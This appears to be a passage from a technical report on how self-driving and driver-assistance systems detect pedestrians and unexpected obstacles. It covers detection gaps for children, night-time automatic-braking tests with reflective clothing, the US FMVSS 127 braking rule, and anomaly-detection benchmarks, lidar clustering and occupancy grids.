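The largest measured difference between groups is between children and adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and found a miss rate 20.14 percent higher for children than for adults. All eight did significantly worse on children, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

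The 20.14 percent appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the study's measure of bias is one miss rate minus the other. A detector that missed 30 of every 100 adults would then miss about 50 of every 100 children.

Size probably accounts for part of the gap. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult 60 metres away is 28 pixels tall. A 1.1-metre child at the same distance is 18 pixels tall, about the same as an adult 93 metres away. A shortage of training examples may also contribute, since *nuScenes* has a hundred adult boxes for every child box. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help separate the two causes. If size is the main cause, a higher-resolution camera would help more than extra pictures of children.

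A car processes many images of the same pedestrian, so it can miss the person in one image and still detect them in others, but frequent misses can delay its response. For example, a tracker might need three detections in a row at ten frames a second. If the detector finds an adult in 70 percent of frames, the third consecutive detection comes on average in the sixth or seventh frame. If it finds a child in 50 percent of frames, the third comes on average in the fourteenth. The difference is about three quarters of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels about ten metres. This calculation assumes that misses are independent, but real misses tend to cluster, which could make the delay much longer for some children.

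Evidence on skin tone is less clear. *Bias Behind the Wheel* also compared pedestrians by gender and skin tone, but identified age as the attribute with significant bias overall. Results for skin tone can easily vary with how researchers select people. Annotators have to judge skin tone from the picture, and with the same camera as above, a head 60 metres away is about four pixels high. They can therefore label mainly people who are close and well lit, whom detectors seldom miss, so a gap that exists only at night or at long range may not show up in the average. Results also depend on the mix of day and night scenes and on whether clothing covers most of the skin. Finding no significant difference overall is reassuring about typical conditions, but it doesn't rule out a gap in the conditions where most pedestrians die.

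None of these studies reports a separate miss rate for people walking bicycles. The closest to a direct test is Thatcham's recreation of the Tempe crash, which used one dummy, one car model and one crossing. A useful image study would compare the same people at the same distances with and without a bicycle, and would count both misses and "cyclist" or "bicycle" labels as errors.

### Reflective clothing and dark roads

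The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, tested whether more visible clothing and better street lighting help automatic emergency braking. In the set-up Spivey (2024) describes, a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester each drove at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its joints and limbs. Light towers set the crosswalk's average illumination at 0, 10 or 20 lux. That makes 12 combinations of clothing and lighting for each car, not counting changes to the headlight setting.

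The Subaru stopped in every run but one (Carrier Management, 2025). In that run, the dummy wore reflective strips under 10 lux of lighting, and the car still slowed by more than 80 percent, to under 5 mph. The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy repeatedly. Both hit it when it wore the reflective strips, and the Honda also hit it when it wore the reflective jacket (Planetizen, 2025).

More light didn't always help either. One of these two cars slowed less for the dummy in white when the road was brighter. Safety+Health reports that when the dummy wore black and the road was unlit, both cars slowed substantially with high beams. With low beams, one didn't slow at all and the other lost less than a third of its speed, so it was still going at least 17 mph.

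Road workers wear strips on their arms and legs because human drivers quickly recognize the moving pattern as a person. David Kidd of IIHS, one of the researchers, said that the strips "probably confounded" the cars' sensors, but nobody has established how. A camera exposed for bright strips may fail to capture the dark body between them, leaving separate patches that don't resemble a pedestrian. The software may also have detected the dummy but given it a confidence score too low to trigger braking. Outsiders at a track test can observe only the car's braking, so they can't tell whether the car missed, misclassified or discarded the dummy, or treated it as harmless. Carmakers could settle the question by publishing the detections and scores from the same runs.

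The Subaru's results are strong evidence that 2023 technology could handle the task, at least at 25 mph. They don't show that every Forester would do as well with a child, a crouching worker or a person pushing a bicycle. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car would need more than three times the distance to brake from 45 mph.

Crash records also show that automatic braking is less effective in the dark. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that it reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. The 27 percent average overstates the benefit on dark roads and understates it elsewhere. If a quarter of pedestrian crashes happened on dark roads and the system prevented none of them, it would have to prevent 36 percent of the others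 to reach 27 percent overall.

These crash figures come from cars already on the road, some older than the three in the track test. IIHS began to emphasize night-time performance in its ratings, and says carmakers are working on it.

### The US rule on pedestrian braking

The United States has adopted a rule that would require pedestrian braking to work in the dark, but carmakers don't yet have to comply. NHTSA issued the rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in May 2024. It requires all new passenger cars, and other new light vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), to warn the driver and brake automatically when they are about to hit a pedestrian or a vehicle ahead.

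The rule's main requirements, as National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarizes them, are that cars must:

- avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in the same lane at speeds up to 62 mph
- detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness
- apply the brakes for an imminent collision at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian.

SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* says cars must brake for pedestrians at speeds from 6.2 to 45.3 mph. The Uber car in Tempe was traveling just within that range, and the Mustang Mach-E in Philadelphia was far above it. Having to brake is a weaker requirement than having to avoid the collision, which the standard requires in its specified tests.

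The original deadline was September 2029 for large manufacturers and a year later for small ones. In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in the test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, but left the rule mostly unchanged. The main industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the government reviewed the rule.

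On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years, to September 2031 and September 2032. It did so because preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars had revealed problems at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a new one, although the headline of FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* is worded as if the delay were final.

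The carmakers' main objection concerns collisions with vehicles ahead more than those with pedestrians. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that they consider it unrealistic to require a car to avoid every collision with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and that the industry group expects erratic, unpredictable braking. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

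Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have complained about systems that braked for the shadow of an overpass or for a guardrail on a bend. This rule doesn't cover heavy trucks, and their systems may behave differently from a car's. The agency has asked for data on the risks of unexpected braking.

NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking to its consumer rating programme from model year 2026, but in September 2025 it postponed the change by one model year. The programme can encourage carmakers to improve, but doesn't oblige them to.

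### Patterns made to defeat a detector

The reflective strips confused the cars by accident, but researchers have also shown that clothing or objects with deliberately designed patterns can stop software from detecting a person it would otherwise find. These patterns exploit features that a network has learned to associate with people or with background, and a human would usually still recognize the wearer at once. They tend to work best against the detector they were designed for, and less well on other detectors or when distance, lighting and folds in the fabric change their appearance. A pattern that works on single images also may not stop a car from reacting to someone it tracks over many frames. For road safety, it matters more that a detector can depend on surface patterns that have little to do with whether a person is there.

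### Robotaxis with lidar

Most of these results concern cameras, or driver-assistance systems that rely heavily on them. The difference between low and high beams shouldn't matter much to lidar, which doesn't need headlights. In *nuScenes*, a lidar detector was 36 percent less accurate on night scenes than on the validation data as a whole, and two camera detectors were 55 and 58 percent less accurate. These figures combine all object classes and come from 2020 detectors, so today's pedestrian detectors may do considerably better.

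The lidar detector's large loss is odd, since darkness barely affects the sensor. The developers note that their night scenes contain very few objects and that annotators find poorly visible objects harder to label. If those problems lowered all the scores by the same proportion, darkness itself would have lowered the camera detectors' scores by only a further 30 to 34 percent, and lidar would be even more robust to darkness than the raw comparison suggests.

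Reflective clothing could affect a robotaxi differently. Retroreflective material returns an unusually strong lidar signal, which should make it easier to detect that something is there. But a signal strong enough to overload the receiver can also distort the object's apparent shape, which the software needs to classify it. The IIHS test can't show which effect matters more.

Children are probably at a disadvantage with lidar too, because it measures a small body with fewer points. If a lidar's beams were 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, about ten would hit an adult at 60 metres and about four would hit a child. The annotation rules also affect lidar detectors, because developers train them on labelled boxes too. In the *nuScenes* tests, the lidar detector scored 59.7 out of 100 on pedestrians and 1.1 on bicycles, while one of the camera detectors scored 37.0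 on pedestrians and 24.5 on bicycles.

That bicycle score understates how well the detector performs in traffic. It rose to 30 when the developers counted only bicycles on roads and pavements, probably because many of the others were parked and partly hidden. But a detector that finds people far more reliably than bicycles might have done better at Tempe than one that favoured the bicycle, provided it had learned to tell the two apart.

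A robotaxi's software can also respond differently from an ordinary car's to the same detection. Emergency braking in an ordinary car acts only at the last moment and leaves the rest to the driver. A robotaxi can slow down much earlier, so it might respond to a possible pedestrian even when the detection is too weak to trigger emergency braking.

To stop in time at higher speeds, a self-driving car needs to recognize pedestrians farther away than some published tests cover. The *nuScenes* lidar detector processed points only up to 50 metres ahead and to each side. Uber's test car would have needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph, so a 50-metre range would leave 0.4 seconds to detect a pedestrian, classify them and decide to brake.

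## Tests with objects that were not in the training categories

Most driving datasets have a class for people, but few have one for deer, mattresses or dropped pallets. To test whether camera software detects such objects, researchers train it on ordinary street scenes, run it on pictures of objects that the training labels left out, and compare its output with hand-drawn outlines of those objects.

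Many of these tests use segmentation, in which software classifies every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. A box detector may output nothing for an unfamiliar object, but a segmentation network still scores each of the object's pixels.

### What researchers put on the road

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first dataset devoted to lost cargo. The team, most of whom worked for the carmaker Daimler, used a pair of cameras to film 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet and a football, in 13 street settings. They labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all, marking the free road roughly and the obstacles precisely. They excluded some objects lower than 5 cm from the results because a car could drive over them safely.

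The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists humans among the groups of objects in *Lost and Found*. Researchers used *Lost and Found* to test networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes filmed with the same camera setup. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) points out that *Lost and Found* counts children and bicycles as anomalies, but not other people, although Cityscapes contains both children and bicycles. A network therefore lost points for correctly recognizing a child as a person.

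Later test sets obtained their unusual objects in other ways.

| Test set | Where the unusual objects came from | What the software has to find |
|---|---|---|
| *Lost and Found* (2016) | Researchers filmed them on streets | Obstacles on the road |
| Fishyscapes (2019) | Software inserted them into street pictures; a cleaned part of *Lost and Found* adds real ones | Objects outside the Cityscapes classes |
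| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track (2021) | 100 photographs from the web | Anything outside the 19 Cityscapes classes |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track (2021) | 327 photographs, most of them taken for the test | Anything on the road that a car can't drive over |
| CODA (2022) | 1,500 recorded driving scenes | Rare objects in more than 30 categories |

Inserting objects into pictures with software, as in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), takes little effort, but Chan and colleagues object that such pictures don't represent what can happen on a real road. An inserted object may also have odd edges or lighting, so a network could score well by detecting the editing.

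Chan and colleagues used only real photographs and kept the labels private so that developers couldn't tune their software to them. At least three people checked each labelled picture. Their anomaly track includes animals and unknown vehicles anywhere in the picture. Their obstacle track is closer to what a car needs, because it counts any obstacle on the road, whatever its class, and ignores everything outside the road. Its obstacles include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

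*CODA* (2022) tested object detectors on selected real scenes with about four unusual objects each. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached an average recall of at most 12.8 percent. Newer detectors may do better, but the result shows that a high score on cars and pedestrians was little evidence that a detector would find a dog crossing the street.

Most images in earlier test sets show clear weather. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced ComsAmy, a test set with varied weather and a wider range of anomalies.

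### Two common measures

Most methods give each pixel a score for how unfamiliar it looks, and researchers then set a threshold. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, and the 4 that belong to a box on the road have the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th highest scores.

Average precision measures how well the scores rank foreign pixels above the rest. Each time a lower threshold flags another pixel of the box, precision is the share of all flagged pixels that belong to the box. Here the four values are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/8, and their average is 81 percent. A perfect ranking would give 100 percent.

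The other measure, FPR95, is the false-positive rate when the software finds 95 percent of the object's pixels. The box has only four pixels, so the software has to find all four, which puts the threshold just below the 8th-ranked pixel. At that threshold, it wrongly flags 4 of the 96 other pixels, a rate of 4.2 percent.

A low false-positive rate can still mean many errors. In the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles fill 0.12 percent of the image area, and the clear road around them fills about 39 percent. At an FPR95 of 1 percent, the software would wrongly flag more than three road pixels for every obstacle pixel. In the anomaly track, unusual objects fill almost 14 percent of the area, so at the same rate the software would wrongly flag one pixel for every 16 it flagged correctly.

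Both measures also give more weight to large, close objects. If a test contained one nearby obstacle of 10,000 pixels and one distant obstacle of 200, software could miss the distant one and still find 98 percent of the obstacle pixels. But a car travelling at high speed has to react to the distant one. Chan and colleagues therefore added measures that score each object separately, whatever its size.

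### Scoring the classifier's own uncertainty

The way to flag unfamiliar objects that takes the least computation is to use the scores a trained classifier already produces. The software can treat an object as unknown if its highest class probability is low. But softmax gives class scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0 the same probabilities as −8.0, −8.2 and −9.0.

The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards. It is essentially the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores. Without the minus sign, the first set of scores gives 2.8 and the second gives −7.2. A threshold between the two would accept the first object as known and reject the second as unknown.

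In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) compared such scores on standard detectors. They trained some detectors on everyday photographs with 20 classes and others on driving scenes, then ran both on pictures of other objects. They set each threshold so that 95 percent of detections on familiar test pictures passed as known. The table gives the share of detections on unfamiliar pictures that also passed as known, so lower is better. The FPR95 in the pixel tests is the reverse, because its 95 percent refers to the foreign pixels.

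| Score | Everyday detector, unknowns similar to its classes | Driving detector, very different unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88% | 78% |
| Energy | 46% | 64% |
| LaRD, based on activity in hidden layers | 82% | 16% |

The method with the best score in the right-hand column has one of the poor scores in the other. A developer who chose from the right-hand column alone would therefore have picked a method that fails to flag most unknown objects resembling known classes. This fits the theoretical results of Fang and colleagues, who advised against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

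### Objects that the usual test leaves out

The comparison above counts only detections, so an object the detector missed has no effect on the result. Montoya and colleagues checked how often this happened in the earlier standard test. A detector trained on driving scenes found nothing above its confidence threshold in 59 percent of the pictures from one collection and 45 percent of those from another. Earlier papers' results for the first collection were therefore based on about 40 percent of its pictures.

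The usual test also counted every detection in its "unknown" pictures as an error, on the assumption that they contained no known objects. Montoya and colleagues found 106 of these pictures with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables, both of which were known classes. The test therefore penalized a detector for correctly reporting a person in one of these pictures and credited a method that flagged the person as unknown. *Lost and Found* made the same kind of mistake with children.

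They removed these pictures by hand and added measures that use the labelled outlines of the unknown objects. One is unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that the detector flags as unknown. Another is the normalized open-set error, the share that it assigns to a known class. Suppose that, out of 100 unknown objects, a detector flags 14 as unknown, gives 20 a familiar label and misses 66. Its unknown recall is 14 percent and its open-set error is 20 percent. The old test would have measured only how well it classified the 34 objects it detected.

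On the corrected test, the software found and flagged about 14 percent of the unknown objects that resembled known classes. For unknown objects that were very different from known classes, it found and flagged about 3 percent using scores based on the classifier's output and about 9 percent using scores based on hidden layers. LaRD's scores are based on hidden layers, so it missed roughly nine out of ten of these objects despite its good result in the table.

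Those percentages probably exaggerate the problem on roads. The very different objects came from general photograph collections, so the scenes also differed from the driving scenes used to train the detectors. The detectors also used the confidence threshold that worked best for known classes. Montoya and colleagues note that a lower threshold could reveal more unknown objects, though it would presumably also cause more false alarms.

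Unknown objects that resembled the known classes were easier to find but more likely to receive a known label, while those that differed more were more likely to go unnoticed. The pattern still matters for driving because resemblance to a known class can lead a car to misclassify an object it would otherwise have missed.

### Training with pasted-in foreign objects

Scoring detections cannot recover an object that the detector never reported. Outlier exposure addresses this by adding foreign objects to the training pictures. Ilyas and colleagues used it to reduce false positives on web pictures of road anomalies. They went further than most by training the detector to draw boxes around the added objects as an extra class.

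Ilyas and colleagues first had ChatGPT list objects that would be unusual on a street. An image generator then painted them into driving scenes, either on free stretches of road or in place of ordinary objects. The generator sometimes failed, for example by painting another car instead of a penguin, so a second model checked each result. It corrected the box marking the object, removed the box if it was empty, and restored the original picture if the generator had only repainted the ordinary object. The final training set had 10,702 pictures with 15,604 unusual objects.

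The gain was largest on small obstacles on a road. On the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a detector trained only on ordinary classes found 142 of 557 objects, counting any detection of an object as finding it. After training with foreign objects, it found 474, or 85 percent, with 471 false positives. On Lost and Found, the number of objects found rose from 553 to 1,245 out of 1,928, and false positives fell from 3,932 to 2,565.

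There is good evidence that the detector had learned something more general than a longer list of classes. Of the 90 objects on ChatGPT's list, 20 also appear in the tests, but when Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and retrained the detector, its average precision fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Adding the extra class lowered the detector's average precision on ordinary objects from 40.8 to 38.8 percent. The drop was largest for bicycles, at 3.5 points, and was 0.9 points for pedestrians. Bicycles were rare in the training data, and the generator had painted over some of them. Using only a quarter of the foreign objects kept most of the benefit with almost no loss of precision on ordinary objects.

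### Likelihood ratios

A pixel can look odd because it belongs to a foreign object or because it belongs to a rare known one, such as a bicycle. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to separate the two by comparing how probable a pixel's features are under each explanation:

likelihood ratio = probability of these features in foreign objects ÷ probability of these features in known objects

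Both probabilities are hard to estimate directly. But if a classifier trains on equal numbers of foreign and known pixels and outputs a probability P that a pixel is foreign, the ratio equals P ÷ (1 − P), so a pixel with P = 0.9 has a ratio of 9. Hölle and colleagues trained a small classifier on features from a large pretrained vision network, which they left unchanged, using street scenes with pasted-in objects.

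An ordinary classifier becomes overconfident about features unlike any in its training data. To counter this, their classifier outputs two amounts of evidence, one for "foreign" and one for "known", adds 1 to each, and divides the first by the second. A pixel with plenty of conflicting evidence, say 49 on each side, gets a ratio of 50 ÷ 50 = 1. A pixel with no evidence also gets 1 ÷ 1 = 1, so a lack of evidence doesn't produce an extreme ratio. The two pixels can be distinguished by their total evidence, which is 98 for the first and 0 for the second.

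This change helped most on the version of *Lost and Found* without children and bicycles. It lowered the FPR95 from 6.6 to 1.2 percent and raised average precision from 74 to 81 percent, compared with an otherwise identical classifier trained in the ordinary way.

Hölle and colleagues also report the lowest average FPR95 of all the methods they compare, 2.5 percent over five test sets. That ranking is doubtful because most of the other methods lack results on some of the sets. One of them, UNO, has results on four sets, which average 2.4 percent, although the published table gives the average as 3.52 percent. The new method averages 2.8 percent on the same four sets, but UNO had more training data. The comparison with the ordinary classifier is better evidence because only the treatment of uncertainty differed.

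### Feature norms

Other methods measure how strongly an object activates a network's hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues, who annotated 1,853 unknown objects in everyday photographs, used a score called the negative-aware norm. It is the sum of the sizes of the activations in a layer, divided by the number of active units. Activations of 3, 0, 0 and 1 give 4 ÷ 2 = 2, whereas 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 4 ÷ 4 = 1. A high score means strong activity concentrated in few units, which is more typical of a real object than of background.

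The norm alone also gives high values to small fragments and to boxes along the edge of the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the norm with the detector's confidence and the box's size and position, and trained a small classifier on about 400 pictures to tell objects from background. Training took about a minute, while the other methods they tested took well over a hundred hours.

The combined system found 39.2 percent of the unknown objects, averaged over looser and stricter standards for a correct box. Without the norm it found 37.4 percent, so most of the improvement seems to have come from training on pictures in which people had labelled unfamiliar objects as objects. The system also mistook unknown objects for known classes less often, with 308 such errors against 881 for the next best method.

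### Detectors that work from words

Ilyas and colleagues also tested an open-vocabulary detector, Grounding DINO, before it had any training on foreign road objects. Its average precision was 48.3 percent on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, 26.4 on *Lost and Found* and 19.5 on web photographs of road anomalies. After training with painted-in objects, its scores rose to 54.3, 29.2 and 29.3 percent.

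Results depended on the name of the extra class. In one comparison, changing it from "OOD" (out-of-distribution) to "anomaly" raised average precision on the web photographs from 21.4 to 26.9 percent but lowered it on *Lost and Found* from 27.4 to 25.7 percent.

These detectors have also trained on huge collections of captioned pictures, which probably include most of the animals and household objects in the tests. This helps on the road, because a car benefits from recognizing a sheep however it learned to. But it makes the scores weaker evidence about objects that are rare everywhere, such as a home-made cart. The same caution applies to the pretrained network that Hölle and colleagues used.

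### A person pushing a bicycle

A woman pushing a bicycle is an unusual combination of two classes that most driving datasets include. If the pattern that Montoya and colleagues found holds for combinations, a detector is likely to find her and give her a familiar label. The Tempe log fits this, because Uber's software kept detecting Herzberg and labelled her "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" in turn. It is only one case, though, and *FindMeIfYouCan* didn't test combinations of known classes.

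Methods that search for unfamiliar pixels are poorly suited to detecting a person beside a bicycle. Hölle and colleagues report that their method misses tyres and parts of trailers on otherwise unknown objects, because ordinary vehicles have similar parts. It should likewise flag almost none of the pixels showing a person and a bicycle side by side, since both are familiar.

The tests would not reveal whether software fails to recognize that a person with a bicycle is walking and not riding. Under the rules of SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, anything that fits a Cityscapes class is normal, so software would be penalized for flagging a woman walking a bicycle as an anomaly. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports results on two versions of one driving test, one that withholds bicycles from training as an unknown class and one that includes them as a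 known class. Neither version checks for this failure.

The obstacle track's rule would cover her, since it counts anything on the road that isn't drivable as an obstacle. But its pictures show isolated objects, and none of its published results show how well software handles a person with a bicycle. A useful test would include people pushing bicycles, prams and bins, and would count a wrong label from a familiar category as an error even if the outline was perfect.

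### Describing hazards in dashcam videos

A single photograph can't show whether an object is moving into a car's path. The Challenge Of Out-Of-Label, introduced in *COOOL* (2024), therefore uses more than 200 dashcam videos of real hazards, including kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and plastic bags blowing across the road. Annotators labelled ordinary and unusual objects frame by frame and recorded how the driver reacted.

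*Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a contest in which software had to detect when the driver reacted, identify which object was the hazard, and describe or classify that object in words. The videos came from many parts of the world and varied in quality, so the software couldn't rely on the familiar look of one dataset.

The driver's reaction is a sensible clue to which objects matter, and still photographs lack it. But relying on it favours hazards that someone noticed. If the driver didn't react to a pedestrian in dark clothes, the video contains no reaction to detect, although a car may most need help in that case.

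*2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the follow-up contest, which expanded the collection to about 700 videos with material from two other datasets. Entrants had to estimate the time until the hazard, decide whether the clip showed a hazard, an accident or neither, identify the type of hazard, state who was involved, and rate the severity of any crash. A vision-language model would then turn these answers into a short written report. The paper came out before the contest opened, so it contains no scores.

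They planned to compare the reports with human descriptions using automatic measures, and to have experts rank the best ones. Experts are needed because similar wording can describe very different dangers. "A bag blows across the road" and "a dog runs across the road" share four of their six words, but a car should usually drive on in the first case and brake in the second.

A written report is also more useful for finding rare events in stored recordings than for driving. AlShami and colleagues propose using it to search large amounts of fleet data. In that setting the software can run slowly and use frames from after the event, which a car approaching the dog cannot do.

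### From a flagged object to the brakes

None of these tests includes a planner or brakes. A car may still hit a pallet that its software outlined perfectly, because a later filter discards the object or the planner treats unknown objects as harmless. Uber's software assumed that objects labelled "other" would stay where they were. If a better detector had labelled Herzberg "unknown" throughout and the rest of the software had applied the same rule, the software would still have predicted that she would not move.

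Even a method with an excellent pixel score leaves many false alarms for later stages to filter out. Hölle and colleagues' method had an FPR95 of 0.19 percent on the obstacle track. In a two-megapixel picture with the track's average share of road, that would be about 1,500 wrongly flagged pixels, compared with about 2,000 pixels for an average obstacle. A car can't brake for every flagged patch, so its software would have to ignore those that are small or brief. It could then also ignore a distant obstacle, which looks small and may appear in only some of the frames.

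The test sets are also much too small to measure how often a car would brake for nothing. At ten frames a second, one serious false alarm in every 10,000 frames would mean between three and four an hour, which passengers would not accept. A test with 327 pictures would most likely include no such error. A developer using one of these methods would have to run it on thousands of hours of ordinary driving before setting the threshold. The developer might then have to set it so high that the car ignored many of the objects the software had found in the test.

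## Tests of methods that detect obstacles without naming them

Driving software can also work in the opposite order, first checking whether a patch of space is occupied and only then, if at all, identifying what occupies it. Engineers call this class-agnostic obstacle detection. Such a detector registers the man wheeling his rubbish bin as a solid object about a metre wide in the far lane, whichever class he resembles. Cruise's robotaxi braked for the woman in San Francisco because a detector of this kind had found occupied space ahead.

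### Grouping lidar points above the ground

The simplest version uses only geometry. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so in each direction it returns a column of points. The software computes the slope from each point to the next one up, which is 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 degrees on the back of a van. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses a published algorithm of this type, Depth Clustering. Where the slope changes by more than a set angle, the algorithm marks the start of an obstacle and counts every higher point in that column as part of it. It then groups neighbouring obstacle points and draws a box around each group.

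Bansal and colleagues set the threshold slope at 10 degrees. If one point lies on flat road and the next is a metre farther away and 30 cm higher, the slope is 17 degrees and the second point counts as an obstacle. If it is only 10 cm higher, the slope is 6 degrees and the point counts as road. A low object that only one beam hits can therefore be classified as road. Two beams hitting an upright surface are enough to guarantee detection, because the slope between the points they hit is 90 degrees.

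Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, warn that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ElC-OIS*, instead use a trained network to remove the background and all objects of known classes, then group the remaining points with a clustering method. But if the network labels a flat box as road, its points are removed too, and the clustering method cannot find the box.

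Uber's research group worked on the problem after the Tempe crash. In *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to assign each lidar point a list of numbers, so that points on the same object get similar numbers whatever the object is. The software labels points that match no known object or surface as unknown, then groups them by these numbers and their positions.

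The training labels covered vehicles, pedestrians, motorbikes and road. The main test had 10,127 unknown objects, and a second had 289 rare ones, such as forklifts, tractors and horses. A detection counted if it and the labelled object shared more than half of their combined volume of points. The method found 71 percent of the unknown objects in the main test and 67 percent of the rare ones. Grouping points by position alone found 55 percent and 54 percent, respectively.

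On a separate set of drives, the method found 74 percent of unknown objects. When the researchers first used perfect labels to remove every point belonging to a known class, it still found only 80 percent, so most of the misses seem to have come from poor grouping of points rather than confusion with known classes.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure false alarms. Their annotators had labelled only removable objects, so a correct detection of a flag fixed to a building would have counted as an error. We therefore can't tell how often a car using this method would brake unnecessarily. The training scenes also contained many unlabelled objects for the network to learn from. Nekrasov and colleagues doubt that methods with this advantage will do as well on objects absent from training.

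### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and stores the probability p that each is occupied. Software usually stores this as log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), because it can then combine measurements by adding them. If a cell starts at 50 percent and the errors in different scans are independent,

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds from the latest scan

Suppose a lidar return from a cell implies a 70 percent probability that the cell is occupied, and a beam passing through it implies 40 percent. The corresponding log-odds are +0.85 and −0.41.

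| Scan | Result for the cell | Added | Total log-odds | Probability occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return | +0.85 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 2 | Beam passes through | −0.41 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 3 | Return | +0.85 | 1.29 | 78% |

The calculation doesn't use object classes, so it works equally well for a sofa and a car. But the classical method assumes that the scene doesn't change, as Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Occ3D*. After beams have passed through a cell 20 times, its log-odds are −8.1. If a pedestrian then steps into the cell, it takes ten returns to raise the probability that it's occupied above 50 percent, which is one second at ten scans a second. Developers can avoid most of this delay by limiting how far the log-odds can fall. With a floor of −2, three returns would be enough.

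### Occupancy from camera images

Classical grids need a sensor that measures distance, but a trained network can estimate from camera images which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. *Occ3D* is a benchmark for such networks, built from Waymo's public dataset and *nuScenes*. It divides space into small cubes called voxels and labels each one free, occupied or unobserved. Each occupied voxel also has a class, or the label "general object" if no class fits. The unobserved label is useful for safety because space hidden behind a parked van may be occupied.

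Annotators can't judge depth accurately from pictures, so Tian and colleagues built the labels from lidar scans combined over time. They used annotated boxes to line up a moving object's points from different scans. A running animal often has no box, so its points smear across the scene. The labels are therefore least reliable for moving objects that fit no category, which this approach is supposed to catch.

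The table gives the scores of the best camera network in the original tests. Each score is the number of voxels that the prediction and the label share, as a percentage of the voxels in either.

| Class | *nuScenes* data | Waymo data |
|---|---|---|
| General object or "others" | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Pedestrian | 22.7 | 8.2 |
| Car or vehicle | 42.2 | 28.1 |
| Road surface | 53.3 | 68.0 |
| Average of all classes | 28.5 | 18.7 |

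The network could score 6.3 even if it detected more than 6.3 percent of general objects, because the score also penalizes errors in position and labelling. The voxels were 40 cm wide, so if the network placed a person-sized block of 2 × 2 × 4 voxels one voxel too far to the side, the score for that person would be only 33 percent. The score also doesn't count a bin that the network marked as occupied but labelled "building", though a car would still avoid it. A better measure for this purpose would be the share of general-object voxels that the network marked as occupied under any label.

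Later networks have higher average scores. *ODG* (2025) averaged 35.5 on *nuScenes* data, and on Waymo data it beat the next best method by 8.9 points for pedestrians and about 3 points each for vehicles and cyclists. But an average can rise without much progress on rare objects. The *nuScenes* version has 17 classes, so raising the score for "others" from 8 to 18 would add only 0.6 points to the average.

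Moving objects also fill little of the occupied space. *InfraOcc* (2026), which uses roadside sensors, reports that they account for 2.7 percent of occupied voxels. The share seen from a car will differ, but a network could get most of a street's geometry right and still miss the people in it. *PanoBench* (2026) adds an identity for each object to the occupancy labels. This should help researchers test whether software can track a block of occupied space from frame to frame, which it must do to measure the block's speed.

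### Motion as a clue

If a patch of road was empty half a second ago and is occupied now, something has moved into it, whatever it looks like. At Tempe, Herzberg walked at about 1.6 metres per second, so she would have moved two 40 cm voxels sideways in half a second. In the tenth of a second between two scans, she would have moved only 16 cm, so the software needs several scans to detect the movement reliably.

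It also has to subtract the car's own movement. If its estimate of the car's heading is off by half a degree, a stationary object 60 metres away appears to shift by about half a metre. Radar measures speed directly but registers little sideways movement, as with the crossing trucks in Florida. A mattress lying in the road has no motion to detect.

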